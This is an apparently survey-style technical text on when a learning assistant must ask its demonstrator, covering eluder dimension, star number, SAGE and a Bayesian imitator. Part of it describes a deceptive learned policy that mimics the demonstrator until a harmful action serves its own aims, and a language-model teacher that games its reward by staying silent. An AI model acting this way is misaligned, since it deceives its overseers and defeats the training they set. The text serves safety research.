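The eluder dimension of linear functions of d variables is d. As in the navigation task, a function's values on earlier inputs determine its value on any linear combination of them, so each input in an eluder sequence must be linearly independent of the earlier ones. If it is, some list of weights gives 0 on every earlier input and 1 on the new one. Adding those weights to the true ones gives a function that matches the true function on every earlier input and differs from it on the new one.

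### Why it equals the KWIK bound

Suppose a learner abstains only when the rules in its version space disagree. When they disagree on an input, at least one of them differs from h* there, although it agreed with h* on every earlier input the learner asked about. The inputs on which the learner abstains therefore form an eluder sequence, so their number is at most the eluder dimension.

No learner can do better, because an adversary can present the longest eluder sequence and label it with h*. At each input, h* and some other rule both fit everything the learner has seen but give different answers. Any answer would be wrong under at least one of them, so a learner that may never be wrong has to abstain. Allowing occasional failure reduces abstentions only a little. If a run may fail with probability at most δ, the learner can give each of the two answers with probability at most δ, so it abstains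 on each input with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ at 5 percent, it still abstains on at least 90 percent of the sequence on average.

The identity also follows from two published results. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that their extended Littlestone dimension, with no mistakes allowed, is the optimal KWIK bound for deterministic learners. For a finite class, they compute it recursively. The learner's opponent chooses an input on which the rules disagree, and a label for it, so that the remaining rules have the largest possible dimension. The dimension of the whole class is one more than that. It is therefore the length of the longest sequence of labeled inputs in which the rules consistent with the earlier labels disagree on each new input. Hanneke (2024) describes the eluder dimension in the same way in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*.

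Hanneke also proved that the eluder dimension of a class H of accept-or-decline rules is at least log₂|H|. The eluder picks any input on which the rules disagree and gives it the label that keeps at least half of them. With 1,024 rules, it can do this at least ten times. With infinitely many rules, it can continue forever, so no infinite class of accept-or-decline rules has a finite KWIK bound. The result does not apply to infinite classes such as linear functions, because their labels can take infinitely many values.

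The number of abstentions that a finite class H can require ranges from log₂|H| to |H| − 1. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives an example at the low end. A parity rule accepts a message if an odd number of the features in a fixed set are present. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 such rules, but the learner needs only ten abstentions because it can combine labels as it would for a linear function, using arithmetic modulo 2.

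### Exceptions and boundaries

The eluder dimension allows for inputs that arrive in the worst possible order, while a related measure, the star number, ignores order. A set of inputs is a star set if, for each input in it, some rule disagrees with h* on that input but agrees on all the others. The star number is the size of the largest star set. In effect, it counts how many separate one-off exceptions the class allows. A star set listed in any order is an eluder sequence, so the star number never exceeds the eluder dimension.

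The table compares three classes of 1,024 rules each. The first contains the rule "decline everyone" and 1,023 rules that decline everyone except one sender.

| Hypothesis class | Littlestone dimension (mistakes) | Star number | Eluder dimension (KWIK abstentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one exception among 1,023 senders | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Limits on meeting length | 10 | 2 | 1,023 |
| Parities of ten features | 10 | 10 | 10 |

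A limit on meeting length has a star number of 2, because only the longest acceptable meeting and the shortest unacceptable one can each be reclassified without reclassifying any other. A KWIK learner may still need to abstain 1,023 times if an adversary presents meeting lengths that approach the limit one step at a time.

These two patterns account for every large eluder dimension. Li, Foster and colleagues link every pair of inputs in an eluder sequence and color each link by whether the rule that departs from h* at the earlier input agrees with h* at the later one. Ramsey's theorem, from combinatorics, guarantees that a long enough sequence contains a large group of inputs whose links all have the same color. If the rules agree with h* on the later inputs, the group is a star set, as with exceptions. If they disagree, it is a chain of thresholds. A sequence of more than 4^m inputs must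 contain one of these patterns with more than m inputs.

When inputs arrive in random order, the star number s limits how often a learner has to ask. Among any t inputs, the ones whose labels can't be determined from the other t − 1 labels form a star set, so there are at most s of them. The probability that the learner has to ask about the last input is therefore at most s/t. For a limit on meeting length, s is 2, which gives the earlier figure of 2/t. If the class allows 1,023 exceptions, s/t doesn't limit the questions until the stream is longer than 1,023 inputs.

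The disagreement coefficient refines this for a particular distribution of inputs. For each fraction r, there is a set of rules that differ from h* on at most that fraction of inputs, and a share of inputs on which at least one rule in the set differs from h*. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to r. Limits on meeting length that are each wrong on at most 1 percent of invitations together differ from the true limit on at most 2 percent, so the coefficient is 2. If instead the demonstrator declines everyone and 1,023 senders write equally often, each rule with one exception is wrong on only 1 in 1,023 messages. But every message has a rule that is wrong on it, so the coefficient is 1,023.

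How often the assistant has to ask about exceptions depends heavily on how the mail is distributed among senders. If each sender writes half as often as the one before, the coefficient for exceptions is at most 2, because the infrequent senders together account for very little mail. An assistant reading such an inbox has few questions to ask about exceptions in any fixed period, although it may ask about a new sender at any time.

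As Li, Foster and colleagues recount, Hanneke and Yang proved that nearly all such measures for active learning equal the star number under the worst distribution. Without noise, the disagreement coefficient is therefore at most the star number, which is at most the eluder dimension. Hanneke also found that the product of the star number and the Littlestone dimension is at least log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. For an infinite class of accept-or-decline rules, at least one of the two must be infinite, so the class is hard either for a learner with a mistake bound or for one that asks about random inputs when unsure.

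### Noisy answers

For noisy labels, the definition has to allow for approximate agreement. Let f* be the true function, such as the probability that the demonstrator accepts. At a scale ε, an eluder sequence x₁, x₂, … must include, for each input xᵢ, some function f in the class for which

|f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε, while the sum of (f(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² over all earlier inputs xⱼ is at most ε².

In other words, f has stayed close to the truth so far but now departs from it. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence at that scale or any larger one. Russo and Van Roy's original version compares any two functions in the class, rather than each function with f*, and can be somewhat larger.

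For linear functions, the dimension depends on the scale ε. Take the case of one feature, where the true weight is 0 and other weights may lie between −1 and 1. Without noise, a single nonzero input reveals the weight. If ε is 0.01, the eluder can start with an input just above 0.01, which barely constrains the weight, and then present larger and larger ones. The square of each new input must exceed the sum of the squares of all the earlier ones, so this sum at least doubles each time. Fifteen such inputs fit between 0 and 1. With d features, inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length at most R, the dimension is on the order of d · log(R/ε), and Li, Foster and colleagues show that this is tight up to a constant.

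Hanneke determined which classes have a finite dimension at scale ε. Roughly, they are the classes where every function is within a small distance, at every input, of some function on a finite list. Probabilities that change smoothly with a few bounded features meet this condition, but sharp cutoffs at arbitrary real numbers don't, because any two different cutoffs give opposite answers at some input.

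Russo and Van Roy use the eluder dimension to limit how often a learner can be uncertain. Their learner keeps every function whose predictions are close enough to a least-squares fit on the inputs it has observed. The width at a new input is the gap between the highest and lowest values these functions give it. They prove that the width can exceed ε on at most (4β/ε² + 1)d observed inputs, where d is the eluder dimension and β controls how far a function can be from the fit and still be kept. If the width exceeded ε more often, some input would depend on many separate groups of earlier ones. Two functions that differed by more than ε on that input would also differ on every group, so at least one of them would be too far from the fit to be kept.

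This result yields a KWIK learner for noisy answers. It abstains when the width exceeds ε and otherwise answers with the midpoint, which is within ε/2 of the truth as long as f* remains plausible. For a finite class and yes-or-no labels, setting β to 2 ln(|H|/δ) keeps f* plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The bound on abstentions doesn't depend on the length of the run, and the inputs may depend on earlier replies.

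Suppose there are 1,024 candidate functions, and each gives every message either a 40 or a 60 percent probability of "accept". If the learner must be accurate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, it abstains at most about 85,000 times when the functions follow the parity pattern, and at most about 8.7 million times when they follow the pattern of exceptions or limits. The noisy union algorithm's bound grows with the number of policies, so it is no lower for the parity pattern.

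The definition can also handle other kinds of feedback. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses one function to measure past evidence and another for the remaining uncertainty. This is useful when the feedback, such as which of two options a person prefers, is not the quantity the learner must predict.

### SAGE

SAGE, the algorithm that Sekhari, Sridharan, Sun and Wu present in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, asks only when it can't tell which action is likeliest, like the samplers of Dekel and colleagues. An adversary may choose the inputs, but the demonstrator's probabilities must follow some function f* in a known class F. For each input, SAGE takes these steps:

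1. A regression oracle, which can be any online method for fitting functions in F, supplies an estimate of the demonstrator's probabilities. SAGE takes the action with the highest estimated probability.
2. SAGE finds all the functions in F that have stayed close to the oracle's estimates on the inputs it has queried. The allowed total of squared differences depends on how well the oracle is guaranteed to perform.
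3. It calculates the width, which here is the largest distance between the estimate for the new input and the value of any plausible function.
4. It compares the width with the estimated margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the margin is at most twice the width, it queries the label and passes it to the oracle. Otherwise, it learns nothing from this round.

If the oracle estimates 70 percent for "accept" and 30 percent for "decline", the margin is 0.4, so SAGE queries if some plausible function lies at a distance of 0.2 or more. This threshold is half the margin when the functions in F give probabilities directly. If they give scores that SAGE must convert into probabilities, the ratio depends on the conversion.

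With high probability, f* is always among the plausible functions. When SAGE doesn't query, the margin is too large for f* to favor a different action, so all its regret comes from rounds in which it queries. Let T_ε be the number of inputs on which the demonstrator's margin is at most ε, and let Reg be the oracle's own regret, which is about ln|F| for a finite class and d · log T for linear functions. Apart from constants and logarithms, Sekhari and colleagues prove that, for every ε,

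- the regret is at most ε · T_ε + Reg/ε;
- the number of queries is at most T_ε + E · Reg/ε², where E is the eluder dimension at a scale proportional to ε.

The eluder dimension appears only in the second bound. The learner chooses the wrong action on an input with a margin above ε only if the oracle's estimate is off by an amount on the order of ε. The oracle's total squared error is limited, so this can't happen often in any class. But the learner may query even when the estimate is correct, because some other plausible function still disagrees with it, and the structure of the class determines how long that can continue.

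If F has 1,024 functions and every margin is at least 20 percent, the regret is on the order of 35. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the number of queries is about 1,700 when the eluder dimension is 10 and about 177,000 when it is 1,023. An assistant that learns exceptions may therefore have to forward about a hundred times as many messages as one that learns parities, with the same guarantee on regret.

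For random inputs, Sekhari and colleagues give a second algorithm that updates its query rule only at intervals. It has the same regret bound, but its query bound uses a version of the disagreement coefficient instead of the eluder dimension. For limits on meeting length, the coefficient is about 2 and the eluder dimension is 1,023, so the estimated number of queries falls from 177,000 to about 350. For exceptions, the coefficient can be as large as the eluder dimension, so random inputs may not help.

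### Why some learners have to ask

Sekhari and colleagues show that, for some classes, no algorithm can avoid the eluder dimension altogether. Their lower bound uses a version of the star number, s, for a margin of ζ. If a learner's expected regret stays below a certain multiple of ζT/s whenever margins are at least ζ/2, it must make on the order of s/ζ² queries in some case with margin ζ. In effect, it may need on the order of 1/ζ² labels for each input in the star set.

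They also show that for any number of rounds T, there is a class of only √T functions on which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T in some case. With a million messages, the class has 1,000 functions. A comparable inbox has 1,000 senders who each write 1,000 times, and the demonstrator may make an exception for one of them. If the assistant never asks about that sender, it can't discover the exception and gets all 1,000 of the sender's messages wrong. SAGE's regret bound depends on the class only through the logarithm of its size, which here is only about 7.

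The upper bound uses the eluder dimension and the lower bound uses the star number, so a gap remains between them. Sekhari and colleagues note that these two quantities are of the same order for many common classes. Limits on meeting length are an exception, with an eluder dimension of 1,023 and a star number of 2, so this lower bound doesn't establish that adversarial inputs force many queries for that class.

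### Neural networks

The worst-case results for neural networks are discouraging. Their most common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a single unit with d inputs is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the weights and the constant. With 20 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is nearly ten million. The comparable figure for a linear function of the same size, d · ln(R/ε), is about 60.

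The proof builds singletons out of ReLUs. A high-dimensional space can contain a huge number of directions that are far apart. For each one, some choice of weights and constant makes a ReLU unit's output nonzero for inputs in that direction and zero in all the others. If the true function is zero everywhere, the learner has to check every direction separately. In the example, a KWIK learner with an accuracy of 0.02 may therefore need nearly ten million abstentions, even without noise. The star number is just as large, and inputs drawn at random from those directions would also give a huge disagreement coefficient. The same is true of any larger network that can reproduce such a unit.

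The flat part of the ReLU seems to matter more than the kink where it starts. A sum of absolute values also has kinks, but *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) proves that its eluder dimension is at most proportional to p, up to a logarithmic factor, when the terms come from a p-dimensional family of linear maps. Sharp classification is harder, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that linear classifiers with only three features have an infinite star number and therefore an infinite eluder dimension. The earlier example in which CAL had to query every label used such a class.

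Many networks end in a logistic layer, which turns a weighted sum of learned features, called a score, into a probability. If the features are fixed, this layer is a generalized linear model. The standard bound on its eluder dimension is the bound for a linear model multiplied by the square of the ratio between the logistic curve's steepest and shallowest slopes. This ratio can be large because the curve is nearly flat where probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For scores between −10 and 10, it is about 5,500, which makes the bound about 30 million times larger than the linear one. A demonstrator who is almost certain about most messages would produce such scores.

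Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) did not know whether the squared ratio was necessary. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that some exponential growth with the size of the weights is unavoidable, up to a limit set by the number of features. Their result uses a version of the dimension based on prediction loss. But the exponent in their lower bound divides the size of the weights by 4,300, so the bound doesn't exceed the number of features until the weights reach a size of about 53,000. The result therefore gives little indication of how many questions a typical model needs.

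Bakhtiari and colleagues also propose a localized eluder dimension, which counts only sequences at scales small enough to correspond to functions close to the truth. For logistic models, this is again proportional to the number of features, apart from a logarithm. They improve regret bounds for agents that minimize costs by replacing the global dimension with the localized one in the main term. The difficulty of eliminating distant functions moves into a separate term that doesn't grow with the square root of the run's length but still contains e^S, where S limits the size of the weights. At S = 10, e^S is about 22,000. Over a long enough run this term becomes relatively small, but it would still burden a person who has to answer the early questions.

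## How does a Bayesian imitator decide when to hand over to the demonstrator?

A learner that asks whenever the surviving rules disagree treats a far-fetched rule like a plausible one. A Bayesian learner gives each policy a prior weight, its probability before any data arrive, and can ignore policies whose weight later becomes small enough. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use such weights to build an imitator that picks actions at random, as the demonstrator would, and hands over to her when the plausible policies differ. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the learner could start over. Their imitator never restarts, and they give the example of a sales representative who emails clients and can't restart a relationship after a bad message.

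### One decision, step by step

The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of policies. Each policy gives every possible action a probability, which may depend on the entire history. The prior weights are all positive and add up to 1. The list could, for example, contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. For each message, the imitator takes these steps:

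1. It calculates each policy's posterior weight. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probability that the policy gave to each action the demonstrator took, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose by itself don't count, because they contain no new information about her.
2. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and forms a top set. A policy belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The top set contains at most 1/α policies.
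3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives. It takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the email assistant has two policies left, with posterior weights of 80 and 20 percent, and α is 5 percent.

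| | Policy A (weight 80%) | Policy B (weight 20%) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Decline | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Policy B has more than 5 percent of the total weight, so both policies are in the top set. The assistant accepts with 40 percent probability, declines with 30 percent and forwards the message to the demonstrator with the remaining 30 percent. If it forwards the message and she accepts, A's weight rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.08), or 87.5 percent. If she declines, A's weight falls to 67 percent.

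The weights only determine which policies are in the top set. For messages like this one, the query probability stays at 30 percent until one policy's weight falls below 5 percent. The assistant then follows the other policy and stops asking. If A is the demonstrator's true policy, this takes about ten replies on average, spread over about 33 messages.

The assistant asks because the policies in the top set differ, so an undecided demonstrator alone does not make it ask. If every policy in that set gave "accept" a probability of 50 percent, the assistant would choose at random and never forward the message, whereas the samplers of Dekel and colleagues would ask.

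### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With twelve such probabilities, the imitator considers 3^12 = 531,441 policies, including hers. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the client's own.

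With α at 10^−14, the imitator made an average of 486.75 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client left. Clients request nothing on most steps and make about 12,288 requests per run on average, so the demonstrator handled about 4 percent of requests.

Taking the minimum makes the imitator cautious. At step 1,000, for example, policies in the top set assigned probabilities from 11 to 44 percent to one combination of choices for the second client, and the policy with the most weight assigned it 22 percent. The imitator therefore chose that combination by itself with probability only 11 percent.

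The 20 runs included 60 clients in all with no losses, so the true loss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The experiment is also an easy case, because the list contains the true policy by construction and the policies depend only on which client is asking.

### How often it queries

Let w* be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. The main theorem limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities over an endless run:

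E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/w* + 12)/α³.

The query probability must therefore tend to zero, although the total number of queries may be infinite. Over t rounds, the expected number of queries is at most Q = t^(2/3) · s^(1/3). (One of the paper's proof sketches gives the growth as t², but the derivation itself gives t^(2/3).)

The proof begins with a learner that sees every action. If it predicts with the weighted average of the n highest-ranked policies, the expected sum of its squared errors is at most 6/w* + 3. If this average is accurate both before and after the next policy is added, that policy must be fairly accurate or have a very small share of the weight. Every policy in the top set has a share of at least α, so its squared error can also be bounded, with an extra factor of 1/α². The top set contains at most 1/α policies, and summing over them adds another factor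 of 1/α.

The cube appears because the imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it queries. A disagreement of size θ adds θ² to the sum of squared errors, but only with probability θ, so its expected contribution is θ³.

The limit is very loose. In the example with policies A and B, s is 672,000 if A is true, but the actual sum of cubed probabilities averages about 1. The limit on queries, Q, is smaller than the number of messages only once there are more than s messages. For the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10^50 if all policies have equal prior weights, so the theorem can't explain why fewer than 500 queries were enough.

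### How closely it follows the demonstrator

All the guarantees about the imitator's behavior require the true policy to be in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w*. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight never rises in expectation, whatever messages arrive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this inverse to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises tenfold is at most 10 percent. Similarly, the true policy can leave the top set only if the inverse of its weight grows by a factor of at least w*/α, and the chance of this is at most α/w*.

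If B is the true policy in the example, this chance could be as high as 5/20, or 25 percent. If that happened, the assistant would accept 70 percent of such messages from then on and never detect its mistake. Lowering α to 0.1 percent reduces the limit to 0.5 percent, but if A is true, the assistant then needs about 30 replies instead of ten before it stops asking. The guarantee holds even if later messages depend on earlier replies, a case that the BBQ sampler's guarantee doesn't cover.

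While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum for each action is at most the demonstrator's probability, and the shortfalls across all actions add up to θ, the query probability. Averaged over runs in which the true policy stays in the top set, the sum of the cubed gaps between the imitator's own choices and hers is therefore at most s/(1 − α/w*), which is nearly the same as the limit for the cubed query probabilities.

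So the imitator never chooses an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. An estimate that only has to be within 5 percentage points of the truth can't guarantee this. Taking the minimum protects her own rare habits less. Suppose she telephones the sender in 3 percent of cases, and another policy in the top set never telephones but otherwise nearly agrees with hers. The imitator forwards 3 percent of the messages to her, and she telephones in 3 percent of those, so fewer than one sender in a thousand gets a call until the other policy drops out.

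Cohen presented the result to alignment researchers in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem includes the risk that training selects a policy with its own aims, which copies the demonstrator until a harmful action would serve those aims. If the demonstrator's true policy is also in the top set, the harmful action's minimum probability across the set is zero. The imitator queries her instead, and her reply eliminates the hostile policy. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that many such policies could deviate at different times, each using up one query, so the worst-case number of queries would grow at least in proportion to 1/w*. Cohen agreed and added that the paper's bound was worse than that.

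### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Two further theorems compare what would happen over t rounds if the imitator acted with the demonstrator's help with what would happen if the demonstrator handled everything.

One theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average strength of the evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that the imitator rather than the demonstrator produced a run, for an observer who sees the actions and their results but not who chose them. Given that the true policy stays in the top set, the divergence is at most

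Q/(1 − α/w*)² − ln(1 − α/w*).

Since Q grows like t^(2/3), the divergence per round tends to zero.

The other theorem concerns any event that has probability p when the demonstrator handles everything. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

(Q / (3 ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z)))³, where z = Q/(3p^(1/3)).

Both proofs use the fact that any action, whether taken by the imitator or by the demonstrator after a query, has at most 1 + θ times the probability it would have if the demonstrator were always acting. In the example, if A is true, the assistant refuses the message itself with probability 30 percent. It also hands over to the demonstrator with probability 30 percent, and she refuses 30 percent of the time, which adds 9 percent. The total, 39 percent, is exactly 1.3 times her own 30 percent. Over 33 such messages, the factors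 of 1.3 multiply to about 5,800, so a sequence of events that she would cause once in a billion runs could happen about six times in a million.

The theorem's own limit is far weaker, because it must allow for unlikely events that coincide with unusually long periods of querying. It falls below 1 only if p is less than e^(−Q), which for 100 messages in the example means p below about 10^−819. The theorem still shows that the probability tends to zero as p does, and that an event the demonstrator would never cause can't happen while her true policy is in the top set. Cohen and colleagues value this result because, unlike the earlier results on imitation, it doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be (a bounded loss).

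### What the guarantees require

The guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the imitator's list of models includes the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many contexts, since a computational model of a person will always differ from the person in some way. They expect that a good approximation in the list might be enough to keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove it.

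The designer must also set α below w*, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. But w* is the prior weight of a policy that nobody knows, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating this weight. The choice of α can make a large difference. In an experiment, Bengio and colleagues used the same top set to block an action if any policy or theory in the set gave it too high a probability of harm. Their system rejected almost every action when α was near 0, and so few when α was near 1 that harm was frequent.

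The comparisons of whole runs also assume fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds to the record of who chose each action. The assumption fails if correspondents react differently when they learn that an assistant wrote a reply, or if the demonstrator answers forwarded messages more hastily than her own mail.

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior weight a weakness. Because α has to shrink with w*, the limit s grows like 1/w*⁴, so halving w* multiplies it by about 16. They don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest informally that the demonstrator could handle the first N messages herself, and the posterior weights could then serve as the prior. If half the weight is on policies that confidently predict the wrong next action, a single reply from her nearly doubles the true policy's weight. The remedy fails if nearly all the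 policies agree during those N messages and differ only later.

### Later uses of the imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum rule to reinforcement learning. Developers often train language models to seek reward while limiting their KL divergence from a base policy that imitates people. The paper proves that this limit can fail if the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian average. In a new situation, such an average gives some probability to simple behavior that no demonstrator would show, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this.

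The same paper demonstrates part of this effect with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The trained teacher mostly said nothing, because an empty reply from the student still earned a neutral score. In theory, using the 2022 imitator as the base policy would prevent such behavior. While the demonstrator's policy is in the top set, the imitator's probabilities never exceed hers, so any agent that stays within the limit relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to her. When no action satisfies the limit, the agent has to ask for help.

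In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen study an agent that maximizes reward and hands over to a demonstrator when the reward it predicts falls too low. The expected number of these handovers grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The agent also hands over at random, for several steps at a time, to explore. Exploration takes up on the order of T^(2/3) · log T of the first T steps. No computer can run the agent exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a guarantee against irreversible mistakes without Bayesian inference.

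The top set is hard to compute for any large class of policies. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating it is much harder than approximating the posterior weights alone. But with a small set of models already in hand, the minimum rule is easy to apply, even if there are too many possible actions to list. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that, at its strictest setting with a single attempt, has the same effect as the minimum rule. It draws one candidate output from a randomly chosen model and keeps it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the average probability across the models. Otherwise it abstains. With policies A and B, it would draw "accept" 55 percent of the time and keep it with probability 40/55, so it would output "accept" 40 percent of the time, as under the minimum rule.

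Several neural networks trained on the same data could stand in for the top set. The 2024 paper on reinforcement learning expresses reluctance to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. In the discussion of Cohen's forum post, Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "inner alignment", argued that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they all make the same mistake about the demonstrator, their minimum probabilities add up to nearly 1, so the imitator doesn't ask.

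## How do worst-case limits on questions compare with limits set by a prior?

The limit on queries for enumeration is uniform. It depends only on the number of policies in the class, so the same number holds for every policy. The limit for the Bayesian imitator is prior-weighted. It also holds for every policy, but it grows as w*, the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, shrinks. An average-case limit holds only on average over demonstrators whose policies are drawn at random from the prior, so a particular demonstrator may face far more questions.

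A weighted version of the halving algorithm has all three. It gives the answer with the most prior weight among the policies that fit every label so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, and the true policy always remains, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w*) mistakes, where w* is the true policy's prior weight. Suppose "decline all strangers" has half the prior weight and 999 other policies share the rest equally. The learner makes at most one mistake if the demonstrator declines all strangers and at most ten if she follows any other policy. The uniform guarantee is ten mistakes, while the average over the prior is at most 5.5.

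A learner can have a finite mistake bound for each rule even when no single bound holds for all rules. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) proves that a learner that sees every label can have a finite bound for each rule exactly when a numbered list of classes, each with finite Littlestone dimension, covers the whole class of rules. The learner runs one algorithm per listed class and follows the one with the lowest sum of past mistakes and position in the list. If the true rule is in the kth class, which has dimension d, the learner makes at most (k + d)² mistakes. For example, the class of limits on meeting length satisfies Lu's condition if the limits must be fractions, such as 45½ minutes, because fractions can be numbered, but not if they can be any real number.

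### A thousand policies

Suppose the email assistant considers 1,000 deterministic policies, each with a prior weight of 1/1,000, and one of them is the demonstrator's. A deterministic policy either accepts or declines a given message with certainty. The imitator's α, which sets how unlikely a policy must be before the imitator ignores it, is 10^−4.

| Learner | Mistakes | Questions | Feedback it needs |
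|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | At most 9 | None | A report of every mistake |
| One permitted mistake | At most 1 | About 45 | Answers to its questions and a report of the mistake |
| Enumeration | None | At most 999 | Answers to its questions |
| Bayesian imitator | None | At most 999 | Answers to its questions |

The 45 is the √(2|H|) bound that Sayedi and colleagues give for one permitted mistake. The last two rows match because, in this case, the imitator is the enumeration algorithm and queries exactly when the remaining policies disagree. Each time the demonstrator answers a query, every policy that predicted the other action drops to zero weight, and the rest keep equal weights. If n policies remain, the lowest-ranked one has 1/n of their combined weight. That is at least 1/1,000, well above α, so all n are in the top set. If they all give the same action, that action's minimum probability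 is 1 and the imitator takes it. If they differ, both actions have a minimum probability of 0 and the imitator is certain to query.

Any α up to 1/1,000 has the same effect. If α were 1/100, only 100 of the 1,000 policies would start in the top set, and the imitator would not ask if those 100 agreed on a wrong answer.

The general theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a very different figure. With two actions, its limit on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities is

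s = 2 · (24 · 1,000 + 12)/(10^−4)³ ≈ 4.8 × 10^16.

Every query probability in this example is 0 or 1, so the sum of their cubes is the number of queries. The theorem's bound on this number is 48 quadrillion, although at most 999 queries can occur.

When the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality turns the limit on cubes into a limit on queries. For t messages with query probabilities θ₁, …, θ_t, it gives

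θ₁ + … + θ_t ≤ (θ₁³ + … + θ_t³)^(1/3) · t^(2/3).

Applying this to the theorem gives the earlier limit of s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) expected queries, which is smaller than t only when t exceeds s. Even at t = 8s, the limit is half of all messages. At 100 messages a day, the assistant would take about 1.3 trillion years to receive s messages.

### What a good prior buys

The limit s grows with 1/w*. The average of 1/w over the prior is the sum of each policy's weight w times its 1/w. Every policy contributes exactly 1 to this sum, so the average is the number of policies, whatever the weights are. Moving weight towards likely policies lowers the limit for those demonstrators, but it can't lower the average. By contrast, the average of log₂(1/w) is the entropy of the prior, which falls as the prior becomes more concentrated. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction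 usually grow with the logarithm of 1/w, whereas those for a predictor that follows the single most probable model grow with 1/w itself. Their own bound resembles those for the single-model predictor.

A good prior can reduce the actual number of questions much more than it reduces s. For example, an infinite list of deterministic policies might have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with α set to 1/1,024. The first ten policies stay in the top set as long as they fit the demonstrator's answers, because even the tenth has 1/1,023 of their combined weight. If she follows the kth policy, the imitator asks at most k + 8 questions, because each question eliminates at least one policy from the top set, and only the k − 1 policies above hers and the nine just below it can be eliminated. Policies further down have too little weight compared with hers to enter the top set.

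The most likely demonstrator therefore answers at most nine questions, and the average over the prior is at most ten. No uniform guarantee can match these limits, because an infinite class of accept-or-decline rules has no finite KWIK bound. The general theorem doesn't show this reduction in questions either, since s is about 130 billion even for the most likely policy.

The risk falls on demonstrators whose policies have low prior weight. Policies below tenth place together have 1/1,024 of the prior weight. If the demonstrator follows one of these, the first ten may agree on a wrong answer, and the imitator may repeat it forever without asking. If the designer wrongly ranked her policy 20th, lowering α to 2^−20 (about one in a million) protects it. A demonstrator who follows the top-ranked policy then answers up to 19 questions instead of nine, and one who follows the 20th answers up to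 38. For any given policy, the same change multiplies s by about a billion.

### Query by committee

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, prove an average-case guarantee for a learner that consults two randomly chosen rules. They assume that the demonstrator's rule comes from a prior the learner knows, that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and that labels contain no noise. For each message, the learner takes these steps:

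1. It picks two rules at random from the version space, in proportion to their prior weights.
2. If they give the same answer, it moves on without asking for the label.
3. If they differ, it queries the label and eliminates every rule that disagrees with it.

After a long enough run of agreements, the learner stops asking and answers with a randomly chosen surviving rule. For 5 percent error and 95 percent confidence, the run must last 84 messages if the learner has made no queries, and 206 if it has made twenty.

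If rules with a share F of the weight output "accept", the two chosen rules differ with probability 2F(1 − F). This probability is 50 percent for an even split but only 0.2 percent when one of 1,000 equally likely rules disagrees with the rest. Enumeration would ask a question in both cases.

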